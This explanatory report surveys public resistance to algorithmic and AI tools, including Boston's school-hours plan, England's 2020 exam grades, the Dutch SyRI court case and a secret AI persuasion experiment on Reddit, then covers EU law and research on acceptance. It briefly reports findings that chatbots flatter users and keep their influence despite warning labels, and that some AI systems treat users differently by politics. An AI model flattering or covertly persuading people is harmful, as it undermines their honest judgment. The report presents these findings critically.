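People who dislike an AI tool can refuse to use it, protest until officials withdraw it, challenge it in court, stop trusting the organization behind it, or press legislators to restrict it. Most of the famous cases involve algorithms that made or informed decisions about people, such as when a child's school day starts, and only one involves a tool meant to change people's minds. These cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can show how opposition works but not how often it succeeds.

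### Boston's school hours

In 2017, Boston's public school district wanted high schools to start later because teenagers learn better with more sleep. To keep bus costs down, it planned to start elementary schools earlier. According to law professor Ellen Goodman's essay *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built an algorithm that could cut the planning from weeks to about thirty minutes.

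Boston Public Schools consulted about 10,000 pupils, relatives and staff. Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018) reports that the outreach lasted 18 months and included 17 meetings. But the outreach did not make clear how the plan would change each family's day. Families saw their new hours after the School Committee approved the policy on December 6, 2017. The plan would have changed 84% of school start times. Some young children would have gone from a 9:30 start to a 7:15 one, and some parents would have had to manage three bus schedules.

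More than 8,000 people signed an online petition against new start times for Boston's public schools. Parents brought signs reading "Families over algorithms" and "Students are not widgets" to a committee meeting. About 80 people testified against the schedule, and five city councilors asked the committee to delay it. On December 22, sixteen days after the vote, Superintendent Tommy Chang dropped the plan. He told families that it had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended," according to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017).

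Chang had defended the plan as fairer to Black and Latino children. Under the old hours, 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8 a.m., against 27% of Latino and 31% of Black pupils, according to GBH's *Parents Demand District Ditch Early Classes For Elementary Students* (2017). Under the new hours, just under half of each group would have started that early, which was equal but meant early starts for more Black and Latino children too. The plan looked better across all grades, where about 54% of every group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m., up from 39% among white students.

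The MIT team noticed that most critics at the meeting came from wealthier parts of the city. But the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People also opposed the plan, arguing that poorer households are less able to rearrange their schedules.

Parents blamed the algorithm, but the district kept the bus plan it had produced, which eliminated nearly 50 routes and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* reports that the routing algorithm cut the bus fleet by 7% in the summer of 2017 and that the district used it again the next year. The district accepted the new routes but not the new school hours, probably because a new bus route rarely disrupts a family's whole day. By abandoning the new hours, it gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

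Goodman points out that the MIT team could have run the algorithm again with more weight on keeping hours stable, though the result would have been somewhat less equal. But she acknowledges that many families might have rejected any large change, however well officials explained it.

### England's exam grades

In March 2020, British ministers closed schools because of the coronavirus and later cancelled exams. Regulators in England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each built a statistical model to grade students instead. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, a review by the Office for Statistics Regulation, explains that each model combined grades predicted by teachers, teachers' rankings of their students, and past results, including those of earlier students at the same school. A strong student at a school that rarely produced top grades could therefore receive a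 lower grade than her teacher had predicted.

In August 2020, thousands of English students learned that an algorithm had lowered their A-level results, the grades universities use to choose applicants. They had to make decisions about their futures the same day. After a public outcry, the government reversed course. According to the *Annual Report and Accounts 2020 to 2021* from Ofqual, the English exam regulator, the approach "did not command public confidence," so exam boards gave each student the higher of the algorithm's grade and the one their school had submitted, which settled the protest quickly.

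The regulators had checked their models and found that they did not widen the gaps between richer and poorer groups. Many people still believed that the models had penalized poorer students, and this belief was a key cause of the anger, according to the review. The regulators had also asked people more about the method of calculating grades than about its effect on individual students. Boston's officials made a similar mistake when they won support for a policy before families knew their own hours. In both cases the averages looked acceptable, but people judged the tool by what it did to them or their children.

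All four British models failed to win public confidence, although their designs differed. Roger Taylor, who had chaired Ofqual, later wrote that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines," according to The Independent.

The episode also affected decisions about future tools. When the education secretary announced the plan for 2021 grades, he promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." The review warns that public bodies may now avoid statistical models for fear of a similar backlash, even where the models would help. It advises officials to ask whether the public would accept a model even if its results were right.

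### A secret fraud model in the Netherlands

The Dutch government's fraud-detection system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), took much longer to stop. It linked records from welfare agencies, tax authorities, local governments and other bodies to find people who might be cheating. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes what the government revealed about how the system worked. SyRI gave a person points for each warning sign, such as claiming one benefit as a single householder and another as part of a married couple, with more points for rarer signs. If the total passed a threshold, an analyst reviewed the case and could file a risk report, which officials could keep for two years without telling the person.

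Earlier criticism had changed the system without stopping it. In 2005, officials began comparing the water use of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities with their stated living arrangements. After the Dutch data protection authority objected, a government investigation service moved this kind of record-matching into a separate environment, which officials called the black box. Parliament later gave SyRI a legal basis, which took effect in 2014.

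In March 2018, a group of civil rights and privacy organizations sued the state. The country's largest trade union, two well-known writers and a council representing benefit recipients joined them, although the court later ruled the writers' and the council's claims inadmissible. The claimants argued that SyRI violated the right to private life and stigmatized poor neighborhoods, because officials had used it only in places they regarded as problem districts.

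The claimants also argued that the state had not shown a pressing need for SyRI, partly because the public's attitude to it was negative or at least reserved. The court rejected this argument, accepting that fraud was a serious problem and that lawmakers had some freedom in deciding how to fight it. The claimants won on other grounds.

The system's secrecy did help the case against it. In February 2020, the court declared the SyRI legislation incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because the system was too opaque for anyone to verify. People could not defend themselves against a risk report they didn't know about. The judges could not tell whether the model was biased against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, because the state would not disclose the warning signs the model used. They also found that the law allowed officials to link too much data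 without an independent check.

The judges said that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself, and they refused to order the government to publish the model. A more open system with better safeguards might have survived the court challenge. According to Privacy First, one of the claimants, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the case, and the government did not appeal.

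The Dutch lawsuit took almost two years, compared with sixteen days for the Boston parents' campaign, but it needed only a few organizations and a legal right that the state had violated, rather than thousands of supporters. Lawsuits like this are therefore a more realistic threat than mass protest to a tool that few people know about. A comment summarizer is less intrusive than SyRI, but a council that used one to profile the beliefs of named residents could face a similar challenge, because European law gives extra protection to data about political opinions.

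### Undisclosed chatbots on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written comments there to see whether AI could change people's minds, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Decoder counted 1,783 comments, which earned 137 "deltas," the symbol users award when someone changes their view. That is about one delta for every 13 comments, although a delta shows only that someone found an argument convincing at the time.

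Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the experiment's accounts posed as invented people, including a rape victim, a counselor specializing in abuse, and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm and that telling users about the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

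The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in late April 2025 and complained to the university. A university ethics commission had given the lead researcher a formal warning but defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the findings important. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The university then said it would investigate. It added that the researchers had decided not to publish their results, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

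The moderators objected mainly to the deception and the lack of consent. They had worked with other researchers who asked first, and they noted that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on its users. But they also objected to AI itself, writing that "people do not come here to discuss their views with AI."

Nobody measured whether people trusted the university less afterwards, but Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that even an openly identified campaign chatbot lowered people's opinion of its sponsor. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether people on ChangeMyView would still trust that they were talking to humans, and whether the forum could do its job if they did not. The forum already got people who disagree to listen to one another, and secretly testing a persuasion tool there may have damaged that.

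After this case, developers of depolarizing chatbots face a difficult choice about whether to disclose the AI. If they tell people, some will refuse to take part or respond differently, and the results will reflect ordinary conversation less well. If they hide it, they risk losing both the results and their reputation. The feed-reordering experiment on X avoided much of this problem by recruiting volunteers who knew that a browser extension might change what they saw.

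### Laws that guarantee a human

Opposition can also lead to laws that apply to every developer, including those whose tools nobody has protested against. One European example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since May 25, 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal effects or affect them about as seriously. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of an Austrian workers' organization, describes this as a general ban with listed exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person explicitly consents. Even in those two cases, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

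Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' hiring experiment valued much the same things. However, Article 22 would rarely help someone who wants a person to read her letter to the council, because a summary of the letter is not a decision about her. The word "alone" also limits the article's reach, because an organization can argue that a human took part. The Dutch government said that SyRI did not make automated decisions of this kind, and the court left the question open.

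The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early compromise draft by member states left the change out. On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU announced that governments had agreed on their position on the wider package (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article remains in force.

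The EU's AI Act places duties on the developers and users of risky systems. Its high-risk list includes AI meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote (Annex III, point 8(b)). This entry exempts tools whose output voters never see, such as software for scheduling campaign staff. Developers must assess the risks of a high-risk system before selling it in the EU and design it so that people can oversee it.

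The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the new date as December 2, 2027, and attributes the postponement partly to delays in writing technical standards. The rules will therefore come too late for the French presidential election in spring 2027.

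The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems count, with the final version due by the end of 2026. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) says that a system must be intended to influence voters, not merely able to. Who deploys the system makes no difference. The table applies the draft to the tools discussed so far, using examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* where they exist. The last three rows are inferences.

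| Tool | High-risk under point 8(b)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate or policy | Yes | It aims to change how people vote |
| App that matches voters with parties | Yes | It can steer people toward a party |
| Chatbot that gives neutral facts about voting | No | It does not aim to influence the choice |
| General social media feed | No | Any political influence is incidental |
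| Comment summarizer | Probably not | It informs officials and is not aimed at voters |
| AI mediator for policy discussions | Probably not | It looks for agreement, though a referendum on the same question could change this |
| Depolarizing chatbot | Unclear | It changes political opinions but may not aim at votes |

Timing and purpose would matter for a chatbot like Walter's. Moving people toward the middle on aid to Ukraine might not count as electoral influence in an ordinary month, but the same conversations would be harder to defend in the weeks before an election in which aid was a central issue. EPD wants the Commission to clarify when the rule covers general-purpose chatbots, since the draft suggests that it might cover those without safeguards against giving voting advice.

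An AI that settles disputes could fall under another entry, point 8(a), which covers AI that helps to interpret the facts and the law in courts and alternative dispute resolution. The entry might cover an AI mediator that proposes how two neighbors should divide the cost of a fence under property law, but it does not seem to cover one that drafts a joint statement about a cycle lane.

Newer laws give people a right to reach a human in ordinary dealings, before any decision is made about them. Under an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which applies from June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar online tool can ask for a person before signing a contract. In the United States, more than 70% of people in a Johns Hopkins University survey wanted a right to a human. This suggests that legislators who propose such a right would face little public resistance, and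 that developers who offer no human alternative could have to add one later.

### Who supports action against technology companies

A general hostility to technology may make some people more willing to act. In *AI, Social Media, and the Politics of Anti-technology*, Zilinsky and Zeitzoff developed a scale to measure this hostility and tested it on two diverse samples of Americans. The questions covered social media, AI, and worries about modern life, and the answers were correlated closely enough across these topics that the researchers treated them as signs of one underlying attitude. Scores predicted people's views on technology policy and their support for contentious action against technology companies, meaning tactics outside ordinary politics, such as protests and boycotts.

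In the German experiment on public discussions, general attitudes to technology hardly affected the AI penalty. But the experiment asked only about technology in daily life, while the American scale includes attitudes to AI and concerns about society. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and staying away from a meeting is much easier than organizing against a company.

People who support an action in a survey may not take part in it. The Boston protesters were angry about a particular loss but left the algorithm's bus routes alone, which suggests that such anger can bring people together even if they are not hostile to technology in general. A survey of attitudes to technology would therefore be a poor guide to whether a city will face a protest. A list of the residents who stand to lose something, and how soon they will find out, would probably be more useful.

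### Tools that met little opposition

Newspapers report on an algorithm that angers thousands of parents but rarely on one that shortens a bus route without complaint, so a collection of famous failures makes opposition look more powerful than it is. Such a collection also leaves out tools that officials never proposed because they expected opposition, and this omission makes opposition look weaker. Nobody has counted the tools that drew no complaint or the ones never proposed, so there is no reliable estimate of how often public opposition stops an AI tool.

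The 2025 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, is one of the better-known successes. Over about a month, residents of the city and the surrounding county posted short ideas online for the area's next 25 years and voted anonymously on one another's. The organizers counted nearly 8,000 participants, equal to about a tenth of the city's population. An AI tool from Google's Jigsaw unit then sorted the ideas and summarized where people agreed.

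This project differed from the cases that failed in several ways. The AI summarized opinions and made no decisions about individuals, so nobody got a worse grade or an earlier start time because of it. It ran after residents had written and voted, so they could take part without talking to a machine. Residents could also see one another's ideas, so they did not have to rely on the AI's summary to know what their neighbors thought. And the organizers told people about the AI, whereas the Zurich researchers hid theirs.

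The lack of protest is weak evidence that the town approved. Roughly nine out of ten people did not take part, and some may have stayed away because of the AI or never heard of the consultation. The consultation only asked for ideas, and opposition could still appear if officials used the results to justify a road or a housing project.

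## Design choices that change acceptance

Nobody knows which of the Bowling Green organizers' choices prevented conflict, because they were all in place at once. Researchers have tested similar choices one at a time, though mostly outside civic life.

### A little control

Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real students had ranked on a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. Everyone learned that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Among people who could only use the model's forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use them. Among those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did.

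In a second experiment with 816 people, participants were more likely to choose a model if they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. When they could not change the forecasts, 47% chose the model. The share was 71% when they could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 71% for 5 percentiles and 68% for 2.

Control also made people more willing to use the model after they had seen it make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, seeing mistakes had driven people away. In a third experiment, 818 people completed ten forecasts, learned how far off the forecasts were, and then chose a method for ten more. Among people who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it without adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had no control. Part of this gap may arise because people without control made no forecasts of their own and so never saw how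 badly they would have done.

People who can adjust a model's forecasts often make them worse. In the second round, those who adjusted the model freely were off by 20.3 percentiles on average, against 18.2 for those who left it alone. But people who could move a forecast by at most 10 percentiles were off by only 17.9, so limited control did not reduce accuracy. People who ignored the model were off by 24.5.

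People also want this control over forecasts made by other people. In a related experiment, letting participants adjust the forecasts raised the share who would use another person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use an algorithm's from 46% to 69%.

A comment summarizer could offer similar control by showing each resident a draft summary of her letter and letting her correct it. The shopkeeper who can take deliveries only at 8 a.m. could put that detail back. Her correction should also make the summary more accurate, because she knows what she meant, whereas the forecasters were guessing. But the council would have to contact everyone a second time, and many people would not reply. Worse, a council could win acceptance by offering token edits that change nothing, since people in the experiments responded almost the same way to a little control as to a lot.

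### Human oversight, real and nominal

In December 2019, Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, asked about 2,100 British residents to choose between pairs of systems for issuing permits. Everyone first judged systems for work visas. Half then judged systems for parking permits issued by location, which left officials little discretion, and half judged systems for parking permits issued by need, which gave officials a lot. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a system's chance of being chosen.

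| Change to the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time, not 80% | 18 | 15 | 11 |
| Each application costs £10, not £100 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Applicants can appeal | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| Officials do not keep and share personal data | Not tested | 7 | 8 |
| Details of the algorithm are available on request | 3 | 5 | 3 |
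| An administrator makes 75% of the decision, not none | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Of these design choices, human involvement mattered least. The 3-point gain was borderline statistically significant, and the 1-point gain could easily be due to chance. Human involvement also didn't make up for a system's other faults, except that people minded a £100 parking permit somewhat less when an administrator made most of the decision. Where officials had a lot of discretion, people seemed to prefer that the human make only 25% of the decision, perhaps because they feared favoritism.

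Differences in design explain much of the gap between this result and the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which a human decision made a difference of more than 25 points. Even in the least human version of the permit system, an administrator handled the application but had no say in the result. "75% of the decision" is also hard to picture, while the job seekers chose between a system in which a person made the final decision and one in which nobody did. People may care less about the proportion of human work than about whether somebody is accountable for the outcome.

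Chen and colleagues found that even a minimal review by a human judge could close the gap in perceived fairness. The public may therefore accept minimal oversight as readily as thorough oversight, which tempts developers to provide only the minimum. Thorough oversight needs an official with the time to check, the information to spot a mistake and the power to change the result. If a planning officer rereads every letter, the council loses the hours it saved through automation.

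Checking a random sample of the summaries is a cheaper way to provide real oversight. If an officer rereads 300 of 9,500 letters and finds no serious mistake in their summaries, the council can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the summaries contain one. Publishing the result would answer the worry that nobody is checking, though it would not satisfy a resident who wants a person to read her own letter.

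### Which features go with acceptance

Li, Lai and Wang, in *From Tools to Agents*, looked for features that developers can change and that are associated with greater acceptance. They combined effect sizes from 136 studies, each comparing how people responded to an AI and to a human. On average, people responded less favorably to the AI, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). The table shows how much that response differed when the AI had a given feature, holding the other features, the task and the kind of participants constant.

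| Feature of the AI | Change in acceptance (standard deviations) | Comparisons with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| People see it as more capable than humans | +0.48 | 21 |
| Using it costs money | +0.37 | 8 |
| It handles many kinds of task, not one | +0.28 | 37 |
| Users know what data it works from | +0.14 (borderline) | 76 |
| Users take an active part while it works | No clear effect | 44 |
| Its results are consistent | No clear effect | 78 |
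| Users can see how it reaches its results | No clear effect | 7 |
| It carries out decisions instead of advising | −0.34 | 153 |
| It looks or talks like a human | −0.38 | 18 |

The gain in acceptance from capability is about three times the size of the average aversion to AI, and the gain from giving the AI an advisory role is about twice its size. Developers often make chatbots seem human to put users at ease, but doing so is associated with lower acceptance. The results for cost and for seeing how the AI works rest on very few comparisons, and the cost result depends on a handful of them.

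Li and colleagues found no benefit from taking part, which they defined as any active role in the process, even just supplying information. A person can do that without any power over the result, so this finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments on control.

Explaining how a tool works may not do much to increase acceptance. In *When citizens meet the chatbot*, an Estonian experiment on government chatbots, people who found the chatbots useful and trusted technology were more inclined to use them, but neither explainability nor the amount of information was related to their intentions. Explaining a particular decision may help more, since clear reasoning and a hearing both made AI judges seem fairer.

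Adding these numbers up could mislead developers of civic tools. The features varied between studies and were not randomly assigned, so studies of advisory AI may differ from the rest in ways the statistics miss. Most of the features also mattered mainly for consumer products and much less in professional settings such as courts, and a council is more like a professional setting. The Cambridgeshire residents also warmed to small tools built for one task, contrary to the preference for general ones, partly because they had worries that performance comparisons leave out.

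### AI as the facilitator's assistant

The preference for AI that advises suggests giving the tool to a human facilitator instead of replacing the facilitator with it. Tessler and colleagues propose that a facilitator could edit a draft statement from the Habermas Machine before the group sees it. AI could also help participants find sources for their claims and write up dissenting views.

*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a system in which an AI interviews people about their experiences and combines the results for others to read. Participants accepted AI for collecting and combining views, but not for making the final decision. One feared that the AI might "change my words," and another wanted to check its summaries against transcripts. Some found the AI easier to talk to than a person who might judge them. A council that used only human interviewers would lose this advantage.

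The main drawback is expense. Gelauff and colleagues explain that organizers of in-person events must pay for travel, venues and facilitator training. Their Stanford platform removes these costs. A facilitator who edits an AI's draft can also introduce bias, for instance by smoothing away a minority's objection. Tessler and colleagues warn against "cooking the books" in this way, whoever does it.

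Software can assist a discussion without controlling it. The Stanford platform prompts quiet participants privately to avoid embarrassing them, which a human moderator cannot easily do in a meeting. Most councils would probably find a human moderator using such software the easiest arrangement to defend, but the Finnish citizens' parliament did not test it.

### Telling people about the AI

Disclosure answers the objection to secret use of AI, which ChangeMyView's moderators pressed hardest. How much disclosure lowers acceptance depends on what people are rating. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, Böhm, Jörling and colleagues (2023) gave 1,003 Americans a recommendation on a public problem, such as fake news or global warming, written by either ChatGPT or a human expert. Half of the participants learned which one had written it.

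When people were not told whether an AI or a human had written a recommendation, they rated both as about equally competent, at 5.35 for the AI and 5.32 for the human on a seven-point scale. When they were told, the AI's rating fell to 4.95, while the human's was 5.47. But the label did not lower ratings of the recommendation or people's willingness to share it. Two more experiments, with 1,301 people and advice on personal goals such as saving money, showed the same pattern. Their results were inconclusive on whether the label made people less likely to follow the advice.

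People's low opinion of the AI as an author still matters because it affects whom they turn to next. In a fourth experiment, 1,004 people read one AI and one human recommendation on fake news and rated both without knowing who wrote them. Half then learned which one the AI had written. When everyone chose an adviser for a different problem, 32% of the informed group picked the AI, compared with 23% of the others. The increase came from people who had preferred the AI's text. A council could copy this by asking residents to compare an AI summary with an officer's before revealing which is the AI's, but it would probably lose support if the AI's summary is worse.

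In *Me vs. the machine?*, people rated ChatGPT's personal advice above human advice, but by a smaller margin when they knew the source. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), an experiment with a representative British sample, found that AI labels made content seem less accurate but had limited broader effects.

Disclosing AI use may reduce trust in the person who used it more than trust in the text. Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed AI use 20% less. Trust still fell when people were told that a human had reviewed the AI's work. In their paper on the experiments, *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke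 and Reimann attribute the drop to a loss of perceived legitimacy. Residents might therefore think less of a council for using an AI summary, even if they accept the summary as accurate.

A brief notice that AI was used may reduce trust less than a detailed one. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers in which trust fell after a detailed account of how journalists had used AI but not after a one-line notice, although so small a study could have missed a modest drop. The reason given for using AI matters too. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI-generated news images when told the purpose was to protect privacy rather than to save money. A council that adopted a summarizer to save staff time can't honestly claim it did so to protect privacy, but it could say what it will do with the time.

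Disclosing AI use reduces trust, which may tempt officials to say nothing, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls furthest when somebody else exposes the AI. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes research on the "Replicant Effect," in which people distrust AI-written text when they believe they are reading a mix of AI and human writing. After one exposure, residents could suspect every letter an officer signs.

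Hiding the use of AI prevents people from using the other remedies. A resident who doesn't know that a machine summarized her letter can't correct the summary, ask to deal with a person or complain. This is a better argument against hiding AI than the risk to trust, because trust might survive if discovery were unlikely.

However, a label is not enough for a tool meant to change people's minds. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that a banner identifying a chatbot as AI did not change any of the opinions of the chatbot that researchers measured, perhaps because users already knew it was AI. Banners warning that the chatbot tended to flatter users slightly lowered trust in it but did little to reduce its influence. A developer who wants to respect users' freedom to make up their own minds would do more by building a tool that informs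 instead of persuading than by adding a label.

### Letting the public set the rules

Better accuracy or a clearer label does little to reassure people who distrust whoever controls a tool. In the British visa experiment, people were 5 percentage points less likely to choose a system from a private company than one from the government. Some AI companies have responded by inviting the public to help write the rules.

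The largest recent example concerns OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, ranked four possible answers to each of at least five prompts on contested subjects. An AI model ranked the same answers using the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility.

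In Anthropic's 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The company trained an experimental model on the result. It kept separate rules for its commercial models but later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

Critics can fairly question whether this is participation or publicity, because OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which changes to make. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant, and it says it is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy. The 80% agreement may be inflated in the company's favor, because the model that did the ranking had learned from data about human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges that such an automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.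 But it published the participants' answers, so outsiders can look for preferences that it ignored.

A single round of consultation also gives only a weak mandate. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* reports that many of the teams OpenAI funded to gather public views found that opinions changed often, even from day to day.

Deliberative forums give people longer to settle on a view. The Cambridgeshire dialogue, for instance, ended with conditions, and anyone can later check whether the council met them. But participants often change their minds as they learn, so their approval does not show that their neighbors would approve.

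OpenAI did not measure whether hearing about its exercise made anyone else more willing to accept its models. Participation can also backfire when participants have no influence. A council could reduce that risk by letting residents make a real decision, such as how much extra weight an AI mediator should give to minority objections, and committing in advance to follow the result.

The table matches objections with the design changes that address them. Entries based on evidence from hiring, permits or forecasting depend on the assumption that the evidence also applies to civic tools.

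| Objection | Change that answers it | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| The AI will make mistakes | Better accuracy, limited power to adjust, published random checks | A long way, if people see the results |
| It will distort what I said | Residents check and correct their own summaries | Promising but untested |
| Nobody will listen to me | An official with the final say, a second look on request | Part of the way, and it takes staff time |
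| You are hiding the machine from me | A short, truthful notice | Answers the objection but costs some trust |
| It is trying to change my mind | A tool that informs, used with consent | Part of the way, since the AI penalty remains |
| I don't trust whoever runs it | Public ownership, no data sharing, public say over the rules | Modest gains from the first two, none yet shown for the third |
| I don't want to deal with a machine | A human alternative from the start | Answers it for that person, if the alternative is as good |
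| This is a job for a human, however good the AI | None | Only leaving the task to humans would answer it |
| Citizens should settle this among themselves | None | A better tool is still a tool |

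## How much weight developers should give to the objections that remain

When no redesign will satisfy a resident, developers have to decide whether to go ahead against her wishes. Philosophers and lawyers have debated versions of this decision, mostly about courts, benefit offices and elections. They disagree about how much weight a preference deserves when no practical answer will change it.

Suppose a public library offers a chatbot meant to reduce people's hostility toward the other political side. Like the chatbots in the experiments, it raises users' ratings of the other side by a few degrees on the feeling thermometer, and the effect fades within weeks. The library labels it as AI, states its purpose on the first screen and lets users stop at any time. In a survey, 55% of the town's adults say the library should not offer it, and many of them add that better results would not change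 their minds.

### What objectors may have noticed

The least controversial reason to listen to objectors is that they may have spotted a harm. Tessler and colleagues recount that in the early 2000s, American officials allocated donated kidneys by waiting time and by how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to elderly people, overlooked urgent cases and treated some demographic groups worse than others. After a 20-year process with many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a new algorithm that weighs ten variables, and doctors and patient groups praised it.

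On this view, an objection deserves as much weight as the information behind it, which is sometimes little. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that was very good at locating defective water pipes. Under community pressure, officials went back to human judgment and found far fewer (Huq, 2020, *A Right to a Human Decision*). A developer who faces angry residents may not know whether the case is more like the kidney example or the Flint one. It helps to ask objectors what they expect to go wrong and then check, as Flint could by comparing hit rates.

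The library cannot identify a harm from the 55% alone, but it might from the reasons behind that figure. Some objectors may say that the chatbot would treat people differently according to their politics. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that several leading AI systems do this. Others may fear that the chatbot would weaken people's loyalty to their own side. Kim and colleagues measured something close to this when a chatbot that disagreed with people left them liking their own party less. The library should look into both worries, however many people in the town hold them.

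### Consent as a condition of legitimacy

Public preferences could also matter because deployment may need the public's permission. The best-known argument of this kind is in Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy*, which uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part. He argues that a legitimate procedure must let people participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by leaving less room for either, even if it produces better results.

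Danaher illustrates the loss of understanding with Amazon's warehouses, where an algorithm assigns each item to wherever there is space. Workers know the aim is efficiency, but they cannot find anything without the algorithm. He thinks such rough knowledge is not enough when a government has power over people, because they must be able to examine the factors behind its decisions.

Danaher doubts that blanket resistance is right, because a short-staffed tax agency could catch more evasion with an algorithm, and careful designers might make it less biased than the agency's human staff. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* disputes the argument itself, claiming that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public.

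The argument does not apply to the library's chatbot, because Danaher's standard covers public decisions that coerce people. It would apply if the council required residents to talk with the chatbot before speaking at a meeting.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, judge AI tools by six things that democracy is good for:

- treating citizens as equals
- letting them authorize those in power and hold them to account
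- giving them the chance to take part
- helping opponents to compromise and losers to accept defeat
- letting citizens change one another's minds
- pooling what they know

Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions. A voter on the losing side can see how a majority vote works, but she cannot inspect how a model arrived at a consensus statement, and rerunning the model might produce a different one. They are more hopeful about models that reorder feeds or answer conspiracy theories in the "informal public sphere," where citizens talk and look for information without deciding anything.

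A library chatbot belongs to this informal sphere, so Lazar and Manuali would probably allow it. They might not admire it, though, because they value changes of mind that come from dealing with an opponent, preferably in person, and the chatbot makes people feel warmer toward opponents who are not there. They also do not make public approval a condition for using a tool.

The case for requiring public approval of an AI tool that shifts political attitudes grows stronger as the tool reaches more people and fewer people control it. Such a tool changes the electorate that will later judge it and whoever runs it. Sermons, leaflets and campaigners also shift attitudes, and nobody votes on whether to allow them. If persuasion needed majority consent, a majority could silence any unpopular group. But some AI tools let one company hold private conversations with millions of people at once. The case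 is weaker for a library chatbot with a few hundred users, which is closer to a leaflet.

### A right that holds against majorities

Some people think a majority may not let a machine make decisions about a person who objects. They believe she has a right to a human decision-maker who can understand her and answer for the result, even if all her neighbors are content with the machine.

Huq examined four possible foundations for a right to a human decision: that human decisions are more accurate, that people need to take part and receive reasons, that machines fail to reason or to treat people as individuals, and that automation harms society more widely. He argues that none of them supports a general right. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that is accurate and respects due process, privacy and equality.

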